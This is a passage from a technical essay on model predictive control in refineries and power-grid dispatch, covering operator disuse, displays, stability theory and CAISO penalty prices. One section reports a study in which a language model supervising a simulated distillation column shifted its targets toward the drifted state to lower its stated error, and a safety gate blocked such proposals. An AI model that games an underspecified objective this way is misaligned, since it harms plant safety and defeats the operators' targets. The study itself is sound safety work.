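Boder has also met more ordinary reasons for keeping the controller off. An operator may have been on leave during the training, or may prefer to run the unit by hand, as some drivers prefer not to use cruise control. The engineers may have left out a limit that the operators care about, so he advises engineers to sit down with shift operators during the design and ask how they run the unit manually. Operators also tend to switch off all of a large controller when one part works badly, even if they could isolate the fault and keep the rest running.

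### A better display, and its limited use

In *The MPC elucidator*, human-factors researchers Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) designed a display to help operators understand MPC. They first analysed the mental work the operators' task required. They found that the existing displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not effectively support operators in monitoring, diagnosing or controlling the MPC.

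The regenerator display in the MIT notes is one of these older pages. It shows one temperature with more than 25 other entries, including weights, ramp rates and the value at which the temperature is predicted to settle. A typical controller in the notes has 20 to 30 controlled variables and 6 to 8 manipulated ones, each with its own settings.

The redesign gives every variable a small graphical symbol that shows its current value against the operator's limits and the engineers' hard limits, so a clamped variable stands out. The symbol also shows whether the optimizer's objective is to maximize the variable, minimize it or return it to a resting value, and whether a valve has reached the end of its travel. An overview page adds alerts and recent trends, and a what-if function lets operators explore a change before they make it. Guerlain and her co-authors concluded that such a design can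 make working with the controller much less complex and improve people's understanding of it. Honeywell received a patent for the symbols, *Process variable generalized graphical device display and methods regarding same* (Bullemer, Guerlain and Jamieson, 2005).

Elnawawi and colleagues heard from contacts in industry that companies had not adopted the product as widely as expected, and in 2021 they found many of the original problems still present in commercial packages. There is also little evidence of how much operators benefit from better displays. Ranjan and Kaisare found few studies that measured the difficulties operators have with MPC, so they built a simulated plant with two reactors and a separator, in which an MPC supervises the single-loop controllers. The simulator records every keystroke and mouse movement and can work with eye trackers. Researchers can use it to compare how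 operators with different experience respond to the same fault.

*Human-Automation Interaction Strategies* (Guerlain, 2002), a one-page summary of research on automation, also recommends letting operators set their own temporary alerts. For example, an operator who tightens a limit because of a faulty analyser could ask for a reminder when the analyser recovers. Guerlain lists loss of skill among the classic problems of automation, which matters here because an operator who rarely runs the unit by hand may be out of practice when the controller switches off and they have to take over.

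### How much the controllers run and what they earn

*Best practices improve control system performance*, a trade article in Oil & Gas Journal, gives the most specific figures on how much of the time controllers run. It probably dates from the early to mid-2000s, since it describes Qin and Badgwell's survey as recent. The article cites a Shell survey in which advanced controllers ran 86% of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon in which the average was 77%. It also states that controllers and real-time optimizers commonly lose half their original value within three years.

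These figures are compatible because uptime does not measure value. In the third row of the Shell column table, the controller would have 100% uptime and earn nothing from extra steam. Plants still rely mainly on uptime and operators' complaints to decide which controllers need maintenance, so a clamped controller that stays on and draws no complaints can go without it.

The article also reports that 25% of applications fail within months, another 40% fail within about three years, 25% continue with reduced benefits and 10% deliver increased benefits. These figures are harder to reconcile with the uptimes, because average uptime could not be above 35% if failure meant that a controller was permanently off. Either failure means something milder, such as losing most of the benefit, or the two surveys covered better-maintained controllers. The article attributes the increased benefits in the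 last 10% to good support and online monitoring, and its sequel presents a software product for maintaining controllers, so these percentages need independent confirmation.

Later evidence points to the same difficulty. In the 2010 Japanese survey, a third of MPC users called dealing with deterioration a major problem. Forbes and colleagues say that responsibility for monitoring is vague in many organizations. In their outline, operations staff should check uptime and the base-layer loops daily or weekly, and engineers should check the controller itself monthly or quarterly. If an operator clamps a limit soon after an engineer's review, it could restrict the optimizer for weeks until the next one.

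Some control engineers, Allan Kern among them, have argued that few MPC installations justify their cost. Ford (2009) makes a similar case in detail in *APC — Productivity Tool or Shelfware?*, writing that a "large, bothersome portion" of installed controllers have fallen into disuse. Older control schemes had several layers, and when the top layer failed, the lower ones still provided much of the benefit. An MPC replaces the middle layers with one large controller that, in his words, is either "on" or "off". Companies also tend to buy it from a capital budget and set aside no money for the years of maintenance it needs.

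Ford recommends simpler feedforward control for the outlet temperature of a fired heater, the task on which Cutler first tried MPC in 1973. He would reserve MPC for problems in which many inputs and outputs interact. His complaint about "on" or "off" fits Boder's account of what operators do, but it is less convincing as a description of the software, because operators can drop single variables and some products let engineers divide a controller into parts. Ford worked for a firm that provides control engineering services, and he advises companies to hire consultants to install and maintain their controllers.

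Ford acknowledges that many companies, particularly large refiners, keep trained staff and recognize the potential return. A controller that loses some of its value can also still be a good investment. According to the trade article, a controller for a crude oil unit costs several hundred thousand dollars and pays for itself in less than a year. If the benefit starts at a rate that would repay the cost in one year and falls steadily to half that rate over three years, the controller still returns 2.25 times its cost over those three years, before maintenance. A controller that fails after a few months may return less than it cost. The calculation also depends on the initial benefit, which plants find hard to measure.

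### Language models as supervisors

Several research groups now propose giving part of the operator's work to language models. In most of these designs, the model sets targets or recommends actions, and conventional controllers carry them out. Refineries are also testing AI in the control room. Control magazine's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* describes a project in Port Arthur, Texas, that began predicting steam disturbances in May 2025 and added alarm guidance in January 2026.

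The research designs generally check a model's proposal before it reaches the plant. In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025), agents propose corrective actions and test them in a simulation. If they find no valid action after a set number of attempts, the plant's safety system takes over. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) suggests using language models for broad decisions, such as whether to reduce production or demand more cooling. It advises against them where rules already cover the faults or the process needs a response within milliseconds. *From Detection to Action* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model chose control actions directly and ran a building's heating and cooling about as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

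Some faults leave a supervisor nothing useful to do. In *OperAItor*, 18 fault scenarios stop the simulated plant if no agent intervenes, at an assumed cost of $399,000. In four scenarios where the condenser loses cooling, no single action the researchers evaluated could save production.

A limit on the model's errors does not by itself make its supervision safe. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) treats the language model as a source of settings for a faster controller and derives the bound

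change in plant input ≤ L × error in the setting

where L is the most that the controller's output can change per unit change in the setting. On the distillation column in the previous section, however, raising the top composition by one unit while holding the bottom one takes about 40 units of reflux. A small error in a composition target can therefore cause a very large change in the plant's inputs, even though the change has a bound.

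*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested a language model on a simulated column of this kind, with the same purity targets of 99% light component at the top and 1% at the bottom. Every five minutes the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposed composition targets, and a linear MPC steered the column toward them. Rosenthal compared this with the same type of MPC given fixed targets, at 16 operating points away from normal. The table gives the 95th percentile of accumulated error.

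| Task | MPC alone | Language model above the MPC |
|---|---|---|
| reach the target from a distant starting point | 162.08 | 58.55 |
| hold the target after a disturbance | 0.38 | 3.90 |

The language model did much better than the MPC on the first task and about ten times worse on the second. However, roughly 416 of the 800 runs on the first task failed, so the better result may mainly describe the runs that did not fail. With a second language model, 767 of 800 runs failed. That model was also worse than the MPC at handling disturbances, but only by a factor of about two.

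The wording of the objective caused some of the trouble with disturbances. The prompt's objective was to minimize the accumulated error, but it did not specify that error meant distance from the operator's original targets. At one operating point, after the feed rate rose by 20%, in 6 of 10 runs the model began to move its targets towards wherever the column had drifted. In one of those runs, the light component in the bottom product was heading for 69%. After Rosenthal added one clarifying instruction, the model did not move its targets this way in any of ten repeat runs.

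He also tested a gate between the language model and the MPC. For each proposal, the gate copies the state of the simulated column, runs the copy 30 minutes ahead and checks nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuator range. If the copy breaks a limit, the gate blocks the proposal and uses the last accepted target instead. At the operating point where the targets drifted, the gate cut the 95th-percentile error from 11.46 to 0.77. It could not bring the column back to its specification, because the first small steps away from the specification had all passed the check and the last accepted target was already wrong.

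The gate also blocked correct targets. The specified purity of the top product, 99%, was also the gate's upper limit, and the MPC often settled very slightly above it. This caused 534 of the 590 blocks. At one operating point, the gate rejected the specification itself at the first step, and all 50 runs ended there because there was no earlier target to fall back on. In 318 of the 590 blocks, however, the gate replaced a harmful proposal with the correct specification. In three of the five scenarios at the normal operating point, it blocked every proposal after the first, which removed the language model's influence, and the column performed as well or better.

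Rosenthal's study is a single-author preprint that covers one simulated column. The gate's simulation was an exact copy of the simulated plant, so its only error came from the assumption that the current disturbance would continue. No refinery could give the gate an exact copy of a real column. The gate would need its own model there, and the errors in gains and flows that make an MPC's predictions wrong could make the gate's predictions wrong too.

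## Recursive feasibility in a vehicle that must stop in time

Rosenthal's gate checked whether a proposal would break a limit in the next 30 minutes. A plan can pass such a check and still leave the system in a state from which every later plan breaks a limit. An MPC with a short prediction horizon can fail in the same way, as the example of a car approaching a wall shows.

The car travels at 10 m/s and can brake at up to 2 m/s², so it needs 10² ÷ (2 × 2) = 25 m to stop. Its controller plans two seconds ahead in one-second steps. The objective is to keep the speed at 10 m/s, and a hard constraint rules out any plan in which the car passes the wall.

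When the wall is 22 m ahead, coasting for two seconds would take the car 20 m. This plan breaks no constraint, so the controller accepts it and coasts for the first second. The wall is now 12 m ahead, and even under full braking the car would travel 16 m in the next two seconds, so the optimization problem no longer has a solution. If the car brakes fully from here, it hits the wall at 7.2 m/s. Full braking from 22 m would have reduced the impact speed to 3.5 m/s, but to avoid the impact the car had to start braking at least 25 m from the wall.

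This controller lacks recursive feasibility, the property that if the problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step.

### A constraint on the end of the plan

Engineers can restore this property with a terminal constraint, which is a condition on the last predicted state. For the car, the condition is that the distance left at the end of the plan must be at least the stopping distance at that moment. If d is the distance to the wall and v the speed, the car's spare distance is

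d − v²/4

and the plan must end with a spare distance of zero or more. Full braking leaves the spare distance unchanged, because the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the car approaches the wall. Gentler braking uses some of it up. If the car brakes at b m/s² for one second, the spare distance falls by (1 − b/2) times the distance travelled, so a second of coasting at 10 m/s uses up 10 m.

The table compares the two controllers at several distances, always at 10 m/s.

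| Distance to wall | Spare distance | Without terminal constraint | With terminal constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 m | 27 m | may coast for two seconds | may coast for two seconds |
| 42 m | 17 m | may coast for two seconds | may coast for one second, then must brake at 0.56 m/s² or more |
| 32 m | 7 m | may coast for two seconds | must brake at 0.56 m/s² or more at once |
| 22 m | −3 m | may coast for two seconds | no plan |
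| 12 m | −13 m | no plan | no plan |

With the terminal constraint, a car that starts at 52 m never reaches the last two rows. At 32 m the controller rejects the plan to coast, because coasting would leave the car at 22 m with too little room to stop. The prediction horizon is still only two seconds, although stopping takes five.

The terminal constraint must be one the car can meet within the horizon. If the engineers had required the car to be stationary at the end of each two-second plan, the problem would have no solution even on an empty road, because the car can slow only from 10 to 6 m/s in that time.

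### The theorem

By the end of the 1990s, researchers had published many stability proofs for particular versions of MPC. Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), in *Constrained model predictive control*, reviewed this work and drew out the conditions that the proofs had in common. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, a lecture given in Freiburg, states them for a system that moves from state x to state f(x, u) when the controller applies the input u. The controller minimizes

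V = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_N₋₁, u_N₋₁) + V_f(x_N)

where ℓ is the cost of a single step. It is zero at the target and grows with distance from it. The designer has to supply three things:

- a terminal set, a region within the limits in which every plan must end
- a terminal controller, a rule that gives a permitted input for each state in the terminal set and keeps the system inside the set
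- a terminal cost V_f, which falls by at least ℓ at every step under the terminal controller

For the car, the terminal set contains the states where the spare distance is zero or more, and the terminal controller brakes fully until the car stops. The theorem states that if the problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, and the system converges to its target.

The proof that a solution always exists relies on shifting the old plan by one step. At time zero the controller has a plan u₀, u₁, …, u_N₋₁ that ends in the terminal set. After applying u₀, it can build a new plan from u₁, …, u_N₋₁ by adding one action from the terminal controller at the end. The reused actions keep to the limits because they did so in the old plan. The added action is applied from a state in the terminal set, so it also keeps to the limits and leaves the state in that set. The new plan is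 therefore a solution, though it may not be the best one.

In the table, one acceptable plan at 42 m is to coast for a second and then brake at 0.56 m/s². A second later, at 32 m, the shifted plan is to brake at 0.56 m/s² and then at 2 m/s². At that distance, 0.56 m/s² is the gentlest braking the controller may begin with.

The stability proof compares the costs of the two plans. The shifted plan no longer includes the first step, which saves ℓ(x₀, u₀). It includes one more step at the end, which adds

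ℓ(x_N, u_N) + V_f(x_N₊₁) − V_f(x_N)

The third condition ensures that this sum is never positive. The shifted plan's cost is therefore at least ℓ(x₀, u₀) lower than the old plan's, and the best new plan's cost is no higher than the shifted plan's. The optimal cost thus falls at every step by at least the cost of the step just taken. Because it cannot fall below zero, the step costs must shrink towards zero, which brings the system to its target. Engineers call a quantity that falls in this way a Lyapunov function.

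The car can't illustrate this half of the proof, because its objective of driving at 10 m/s conflicts with the wall. The heater from the first section can. Let e be its temperature minus the target of 10, and w its fuel flow minus 5, the flow that holds it there. Then

e(next) = 0.8e + 0.4w

Let the cost at each step be e² + 0.64w². Penalizing the distance from the resting flow instead of the change in flow shortens the arithmetic. The terminal controller holds the fuel flow at 5, and the error then shrinks by a fifth at each step. The squared errors from then on add up to e² × (1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + …) = e²/0.36, which can serve as the terminal cost. The terminal set can include every temperature because a fuel flow of 5 is always permitted.

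| Step | Temperature | Fuel flow | Cost of this step | Optimal cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.00 | 105.8 | 234.2 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 8.00 | 52.0 | 101.9 |
| 3 | 5.76 | 8.00 | 23.7 | 37.1 |
| 4 | 7.81 | 6.80 | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 8.97 | 5.85 | 1.5 | 2.2 |

The horizon here is a single step, and the terminal cost accounts for everything after it. In each row, the optimal cost falls by more than the cost of the step. From the first row to the second, for example, it falls by 132.3, while the cost of the step is 105.8.

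### What the proof assumes

Nikolaou's *Model Predictive Controllers* lists seven assumptions behind a simple version of this proof, in which every plan must end exactly at the target. The proof assumes that the problem has a solution, the plan can reach the target within the horizon, the model is perfect, there are no outside disturbances, the controller knows the state, the limits do not change, and the solver finds the best plan exactly.

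Small errors can break the guarantee for the car. Suppose it starts to brake at exactly 25 m, but the road is wet and the brakes deliver 1.8 m/s² instead of 2. It then needs 27.8 m to stop and hits the wall at 3.2 m/s. If the brakes deliver the full 2 m/s² but the position sensor places the car one metre too far from the wall, the car hits it at 2 m/s. *Model predictive control of linear systems with preview information* (Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden) shows that the standard guarantees also no longer hold under a persistent disturbance, even one the controller can predict, and that designers have to modify the terminal conditions.

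In a refinery, operators break the assumption of fixed limits whenever they tighten one, because the shifted plan may cross the new limit.

The assumption about the solver is easier to relax. The shifted plan already satisfies the constraints and lowers the objective value, so a controller that runs out of time can use it without losing the guarantee. Nikolaou notes that Mayne and co-workers developed algorithms that need only a feasible plan at each step. This is a considerable advantage with a nonlinear model, because the solver may find only a locally optimal plan.

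### Robust MPC and the margin it costs

Robust MPC extends the guarantee to disturbances and model errors of limited size. In one version, tube MPC, the controller plans for an imaginary, undisturbed car, and a fixed feedback rule pulls the real car back towards the planned path. If the disturbances have a known bound, the real car stays within a tube around the plan. The controller then plans with tighter limits so that the whole tube stays within the real car's limits.

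Suppose wind and slopes can change the car's acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s² in either direction, and the amount is constant within each second. Let the feedback rule be

correction = −(position error) − 1.5 × (speed error)

In the worst case, this rule keeps the car within 0.2 m and 0.4 m/s of the plan, and the correction never exceeds 0.6 m/s². The planner must hold that much braking in reserve, so it can plan to brake at no more than 1.4 m/s², and it must plan to stop 0.2 m before the wall. The car therefore has to start braking 35.9 m from the wall instead of 25 m.

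Of the extra 10.9 m, 2.8 m is unavoidable, because a car that brakes fully against the worst disturbance slows at 1.8 m/s² and needs 27.8 m to stop. The other 8.1 m comes from this particular feedback rule. A gentler rule would reserve less braking but let the car stray further from the plan, so engineers have to balance the two. In a refinery, a margin like this would lose some of the money gained by using MPC to move the target closer to a limit.

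Another approach is to choose the plan with the best result under the worst model in a given set. Engineers can also keep the ordinary controller and tune it until a proof covers the expected errors. Nikolaou describes how Vuthandam and colleagues did this for the Shell heavy-oil column, using its two product flows to control its two end points. With move weights of about 0.1 and no terminal constraint, the loop was unstable. They then added a terminal constraint, which required each plan to end with product flows that would hold both end points at their targets, but the loop was still unstable with weights of 0.06 and 0.07. With the same constraint and weights of about 11, which made the moves much slower, they could prove that the loop was stable despite model errors.

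Qin and Badgwell gave a practical reason why most products did not yet use such methods at the time of their survey. They found that most published results on robust MPC covered only the calculation of the path and would fail with something as simple as a change of target.

### Stable controllers with no robustness

In nonlinear systems, a model predictive controller that was not designed to tolerate disturbances may tolerate none at all, however small, even if it has a stability proof. *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) showed this in problems with limits on the state and in problems that combine a terminal constraint with a short horizon. *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) presented such cases in a journal article.

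A system small enough to check by hand shows how a short horizon can cause this. Its state is a pair of numbers (a, b), its size is s = √(a² + b²), and the input u can be anything from 0 to 1. At each step

a(next) = a × (1 − u)

b(next) = s × u

The controller plans two steps ahead and minimizes the sum of a² + b² + u² over the steps. Each plan must end at (0, 0). From (3, 4), the only feasible plan is to set u = 1, which gives (0, 5), and then u = 0, which gives (0, 0).

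Now suppose a disturbance adds 0.001 to the first number after every step. The state is then (0.001, 5) instead of (0, 5). Setting u = 0 would leave the first number at 0.001, and no second action could then bring both numbers to zero. The only plan that ends at (0, 0) is again u = 1 followed by u = 0. The controller applies u = 1 and returns to almost the same state. This repeats indefinitely, and would do so even if the disturbance were a billionth.

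A third planning step removes the problem. The controller can first set u close to 0, which takes the system to about (0.001, 0), and still have two steps left to deal with the small remainder.

With two steps, the best input jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a differs from zero, and the optimal cost jumps with it. An MPC with a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear limits has no such jumps. *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) studies when nonlinear controllers are robust despite such jumps. In another of the Freiburg lectures, Rawlings (2025) uses the paper's argument to show that neither the control law nor the optimal cost has to be continuous for the controller to be robust. However, the terminal set does need some room around the target. The terminal controller moves the system further inside the set, so after a small disturbance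 the shifted plan still ends within it. In the example above, the terminal set is a single point, which leaves no room for error.

Rawlings does not expect any controller to survive every disturbance, citing the tsunami at the Fukushima nuclear plant, but he argues that a controller has to tolerate small ones to be useful. Engineers can also soften the constraints. *Reformulating Nonrobust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* returns to the 2004 examples and compares different horizons and different penalties for breaking a constraint.

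### How a hard limit can destabilize a loop

A hard limit on a controlled variable can also make a controller unstable when its model is perfect. This happens in processes that first respond in the wrong direction. Suppose that raising an input by 1 lowers the output by 1 at the next step, but the output settles 1 higher from the second step on if the input stays there. With a disturbance of 1, the output is

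y(next) = −u(now) + 2u(previous) + 1

Let the upper limit on y be 0.5, and let u start at 0. The right response is to lower u to −0.5, which eventually brings y to 0.5. But lowering u first raises y from 1 to 1.5 at the next step, which violates the hard limit. To obey the limit immediately, the controller has to raise u to 0.5, then to 1.5, 3.5 and 7.5 at the following steps. The output stays exactly at its limit while the input keeps growing. If the input can't exceed 8, the controller has no permitted move at the next step, and y reaches at least 8.

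Nikolaou reports two examples that Evanghelos Zafiriou published in 1991. In the first, the model left out a short delay. After a disturbance of 1.70 the output returned to its target, but after one of 1.75 it oscillated more and more widely. When Zafiriou removed the limit on the output, the loop was stable for disturbances of any size. In the second, the model was perfect and the process first responded in the wrong direction. A controller with a long enough horizon was stable without the output limit, but adding the limit made deviations grow by up to 45% per step, or by 163% if the controller planned two moves instead of one.

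In these cases a tighter specification made the control worse. A soft constraint would let the output cross its limit briefly while the input moved in the right direction.

### The argument over terminal constraints

Control theorists disagree about whether designers should add terminal constraints. The main alternative is a longer horizon. For the car, a five-second horizon is slightly too short. When the car is 34 m from the wall, the controller could plan to coast for one second and brake for four, reaching the wall at 2 m/s. This plan breaks no constraint, but after the first second the car is 24 m from the wall and needs 25 m to stop.

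With a six-second plan, the mistake is impossible at speeds up to 10 m/s. After the first second, the remaining five seconds of the plan must keep the car clear of the wall, which is possible only if the car has room to stop. The longer horizon works because it indirectly imposes the same condition as the terminal constraint, but it depends on a maximum speed that appears nowhere in the constraints. At 20 m/s, a car 90 m from the wall can avoid hitting it for six seconds, but it needs 100 m to stop. The terminal constraint stays correct at any speed and lets the controller optimize two actions instead of six.

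A badly chosen terminal constraint can be expensive, however. Nikolaou gives an example by Rawlings and colleagues in which the next state is

x(next) = x² + u² − (x² + u²)²

and each step costs x² + u². From x = 0.1, an input of zero brings the next state to about 0.01, then to 0.0001 and so on, for a total cost of about 0.0101. An MPC whose plan must end exactly at zero instead applies an input of 0.995 at once, at a cost of 1. A longer horizon does not help, because the system can reach exactly zero only by paying that cost at some point. A terminal set such as all values of x between −0.5 and 0.5 would avoid the problem, because the terminal controller could simply leave u at zero.

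The terminal set can also leave too few states from which the problem has a solution. In another example, the state is (x₁, x₂), an input u adds u to x₁ and u³ to x₂, and the plan must end at (0, 0). Rawlings shows that a one-step plan works only from points on a single curve, a two-step plan from part of the plane, and a three-step plan from anywhere. *For want of a local control Lyapunov function, all is not lost* (Grimm et al., 2005) dropped the terminal constraint for this system and, according to Rawlings, proved that a controller with a terminal cost and a horizon of at least four steps was robust.

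Some researchers want to do without the terminal cost as well. Chen (2020), in *Stability of Finite Horizon Optimisation based Control without Terminal Weight*, calls this a well-known and difficult problem. He proposes a test based on the best cost achievable in a single step, then uses the result to construct a terminal set for a new algorithm, whose guarantee still relies on that set.

The case for a terminal constraint is strong when the system has a hard limit that it must never cross, such as the wall. Designing the constraint requires knowing the stopping distance, but so does choosing a safe horizon. The constraint adds much less when the limits are soft and the system settles by itself.

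### Why industry managed without the theory

According to Nikolaou, companies had used MPC successfully for almost two decades before anyone published a rigorous stability proof for MPC with constraints. Qin and Badgwell reported that none of the industrial algorithms available around 2000 made full use of the theory, and that practitioners did not see stability as a serious problem. Practitioners wanted to know when a model was good enough to stop the plant test, or how to find out why a controller was performing poorly.

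This is partly because most refinery units are stable. If the controller holds a unit's inputs constant, the unit settles to a steady state, as the heater does. Holding the inputs constant therefore works as a terminal controller, and the terminal set can be very large as long as the output limits are soft. Holding the car's inputs constant drives it into the wall, so the car needs a different terminal controller.

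Engineers also met two of the proof's conditions by habit. Nikolaou explains that they chose a long prediction horizon and planned only a few moves at its start, so the process had time to settle before the end of the plan. DMC-plus comes closer to the theory because its penalty on the last planned input, if large enough, has roughly the effect of a terminal constraint on a stable process. The controller also switches off when a plan ends far from its target, so Qin and Badgwell consider it effectively stable when its model is correct.

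That condition limits how much the theorem could help a plant. A proof that assumes a perfect model would not have stabilized the distillation column with a wrong gain. Operators can also turn off a controller that becomes unstable. Nikolaou adds that a slow instability may not matter in a batch process, which ends after a fixed time.

Qin and Badgwell still considered the lack of a guarantee a weakness, because simulation could not fully replace one. They predicted that an infinite prediction horizon, which makes stability easier to prove, would probably become a standard feature, and that results on robust stability would eventually reach commercial products.

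There had been little progress toward the second prediction by 2015. Forbes and colleagues found that controllers still made no explicit use of uncertainty estimates. Research since then has produced simpler ways to guarantee stability, including methods without a terminal set. But control theorists still report that practical controllers often omit the terminal set and terminal cost because they are hard to design, particularly for nonlinear systems. Some current products may have stronger guarantees than those in the 1999 survey, but common practice still lags behind theory.

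## Power-grid dispatch with published penalty prices

Outsiders can rarely see the weights in a refinery's controller, because the company keeps them in its own configuration files. Electricity market operators publish many of the equivalent numbers, because these help determine what each generator earns and who loses supply in a shortage. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale electricity market for most of California. Its rules are in a tariff, a public rulebook that a federal regulator must approve.

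### How the dispatch looks ahead

Under CAISO's *Section 34 Real-Time Market* (2026), a program called the real-time dispatch solves an optimization problem every five minutes to decide how much each power plant should produce. The program minimizes the cost of meeting forecast demand over a series of five-minute intervals that extends at least through the next trading hour, but CAISO sends the plants instructions only for the next interval. The results for later intervals are advisory, and the next run replaces them.

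Each run starts from the plants' actual output, which may differ from the last plan. The program must stay within each plant's ramp rate, the speed at which it can change its output. Other constraints include minimum and maximum output, the number of times a plant may start in a day, and ranges of output that a plant may pass through but not stay in.

Ramp rates are the main reason to look ahead. Suppose a fast plant can produce up to 100 MW at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh). A slow plant costs $50 per MWh and can raise its output by only 15 MW per interval. Demand is 100 MW now and will be 95 MW in the next interval, then 130 MW in the one after. The table compares a program that considers one interval at a time with one that plans the next two together.

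| Interval | Demand | One at a time: fast, slow | Unserved | Planned together: fast, slow | Unserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| now | 100 | 100, 0 | 0 | 100, 0 | 0 |
| next | 95 | 95, 0 | 0 | 80, 15 | 0 |
| after that | 130 | 100, 15 | 15 | 100, 30 | 0 |

Planning both intervals together costs an extra $37.50 in the first, because the slow plant replaces 15 MW of cheaper power for five minutes, but it prevents a 15 MW shortage in the second. The dispatch tells the slow plant to produce more while demand is falling, which is correct but can look wrong, as with the paper machine. CAISO's rules explicitly allow the dispatch to move a plant in the opposite direction to the immediate change in demand.

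The five-minute dispatch can use only plants that are already running or can start in time. Programs with longer horizons therefore decide in advance which plants to start:

| Process | How often it runs | How far it looks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| day-ahead market | daily | 24 hourly intervals |
| short-term unit commitment | hourly | 270 minutes |
| real-time unit commitment | every 15 minutes | 60 to 105 minutes |
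| real-time dispatch | every 5 minutes | at least through the next trading hour |
| automatic generation control | as often as every 4 seconds | none |

The last of these does the job of the base-layer controllers in a refinery, sending small corrections to plants that have agreed to adjust their output continuously. The slower programs make it less likely that an acceptable plan now will leave no acceptable plan later, but there is no proof that they have recursive feasibility, the property that would rule this out.

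By these rules, the real-time dispatch is effectively an MPC. Plant outputs are its manipulated variables, line flows are among its controlled variables, and demand is a disturbance that it forecasts. The dispatch also corrects for model mismatch. If a plant keeps missing its instructions, the program sets the plant's target to its actual output instead of the output it would reach by ramping as requested. Otherwise the automatic generation control would have to keep making up the difference.

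Unlike a typical refinery controller's objective, this one consists mainly of costs and has no target path. Plant owners supply most of its coefficients as bids, which they may change until 75 minutes before the hour. An owner with little competition could profit by bidding well above cost, so CAISO tests for market power before the optimization and replaces some bids with lower ones. A refinery controller doesn't need this step, because the people who supply its coefficients aren't trying to earn money from the result.

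### Penalty prices

Sometimes the available plants and lines cannot meet every constraint. For example, an area may need 100 MW when the only line into it can carry 60 MW and the only local plant can produce 30 MW. Either 10 MW of demand goes unserved or the line carries 10 MW more than its limit.

The solver compares two penalty prices, which are the linear penalties from the section on weights expressed in dollars per MWh. The tariff's value is $1,450 for unserved demand and $1,500 for exceeding the limit of a line inside the market's own network. If power from outside the area costs $50 per MWh, an hour of each option costs:

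- leaving 10 MW unserved: 10 × $1,450 = $14,500
- overloading the line by 10 MW: 10 × $1,500 + 10 × $50 = $15,500

The solver leaves 10 MW unserved. It would overload the line instead if the penalty for doing so were below $1,400. At $1,300, for example, overloading the line would cost $13,500.

The example assumes that the solver can leave demand unserved in one place. When supply runs short in the real-time market, CAISO's software instead relaxes the balance between supply and demand for the whole system, which may not relieve an individual line. The software only produces a schedule in which supply falls short of demand. People then have to find more power or tell utilities to cut off customers.

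The next table lists some of the real-time penalty prices, in the order in which the optimizer relaxes the constraints. The first four come from CAISO's market rules, and the values for lines come from CAISO's *Section 27 California ISO Markets and Processes* (2026).

| What gives way | Penalty price per MWh |
|---|---|
| reserves held for emergencies, once an operator activates them | $1,000 |
| exports without a confirmed day-ahead schedule or reserved capacity | $1,150 |
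| exports with a confirmed day-ahead schedule but no reserved capacity | $1,250 |
| forecast demand in CAISO's area, and exports with their own reserved capacity | $1,450 |
| limits on internal lines | $1,500 |
| limits on interties, the lines to neighbouring grids | $2,900 |

These values apply while no accepted bid exceeds $1,000 per MWh, the soft cap on energy bids. Once CAISO accepts a higher bid, which may go up to a hard cap of $2,000, the first four values double. The penalty on unserved demand has to stay above the price of any power that could serve it. With a penalty of $1,450, the solver would leave customers without power instead of buying from a plant that bid $1,800.

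The list works much like the ranked objectives in some refinery controllers, but it is still a weighted sum. The order holds when one megawatt of one item can replace one megawatt of another. But power spreads over every available route in a network, so moving 10 MW of production from one plant to another might reduce the flow on an overloaded line by only 1 MW. If the second plant costs $200 per MWh more than the first, removing 1 MW of overload for an hour costs $2,000. That exceeds the $1,500 penalty, so the solver lets the line exceed its limit even though it could have kept the line within it without cutting off any demand.

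In the day-ahead market, the penalty on the same limit is $5,000, so the solver would pay the $2,000 to stay within it. A line limit can therefore be enforced in the day-ahead plan and relaxed the next day under identical conditions. CAISO's real-time software uses $1,500 to decide whether to relax an internal line limit, but if it relaxes the limit, it calculates market prices using the soft cap of $1,000.

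For reserves, the tariff uses a value that rises with the size of the shortage. For one type of reserve, the value is $500 per MWh for a shortage of up to 70 MW, $600 above 70 MW, and $700 above 210 MW. This has some of the effect of adding a quadratic term to a linear penalty.

### Who sets the penalties

The line penalties are part of the tariff, so CAISO needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to change them. *FERC Approves CAISO Intertie Penalty Price Revisions*, published in the trade publication RTO Insider, describes one such change, which corrected a defect in how CAISO set the penalties for intertie limits. The tariff alone is not enough to reproduce every decision, because the complete set of parameters is in CAISO's business practice manuals.

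LeCun's guardrail objectives are cost terms with a similar purpose, and the tariff shows how outsiders could inspect such terms. An exporter can read in it that exports will be cut before local demand, and can argue for a different value before CAISO adopts it. CAISO's procedure is slower than a refinery's, where an engineer can change a weight in an afternoon without consulting anyone outside the company. A value everyone agrees is wrong may therefore stay in force until the regulator approves its replacement. Until then, CAISO depends on its dispatchers to override the software when necessary.

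### What dispatchers can override

A dispatcher reviews the instructions from each five-minute run before CAISO sends them. If a large plant or line fails, dispatchers can switch to a contingency mode that plans in ten-minute intervals and includes the emergency reserves. When they need at least 300 MW, they can use a mode that skips the optimization and dispatches the reserves first, from cheapest to most expensive, and then other plants that can respond within ten minutes.

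If the normal optimization fails to find a solution, the software can produce a list of available plants in order of price. This list ignores line limits and losses, so the dispatcher must consider actual conditions when choosing from it. Until someone uses the list, market prices stay at their last calculated values.

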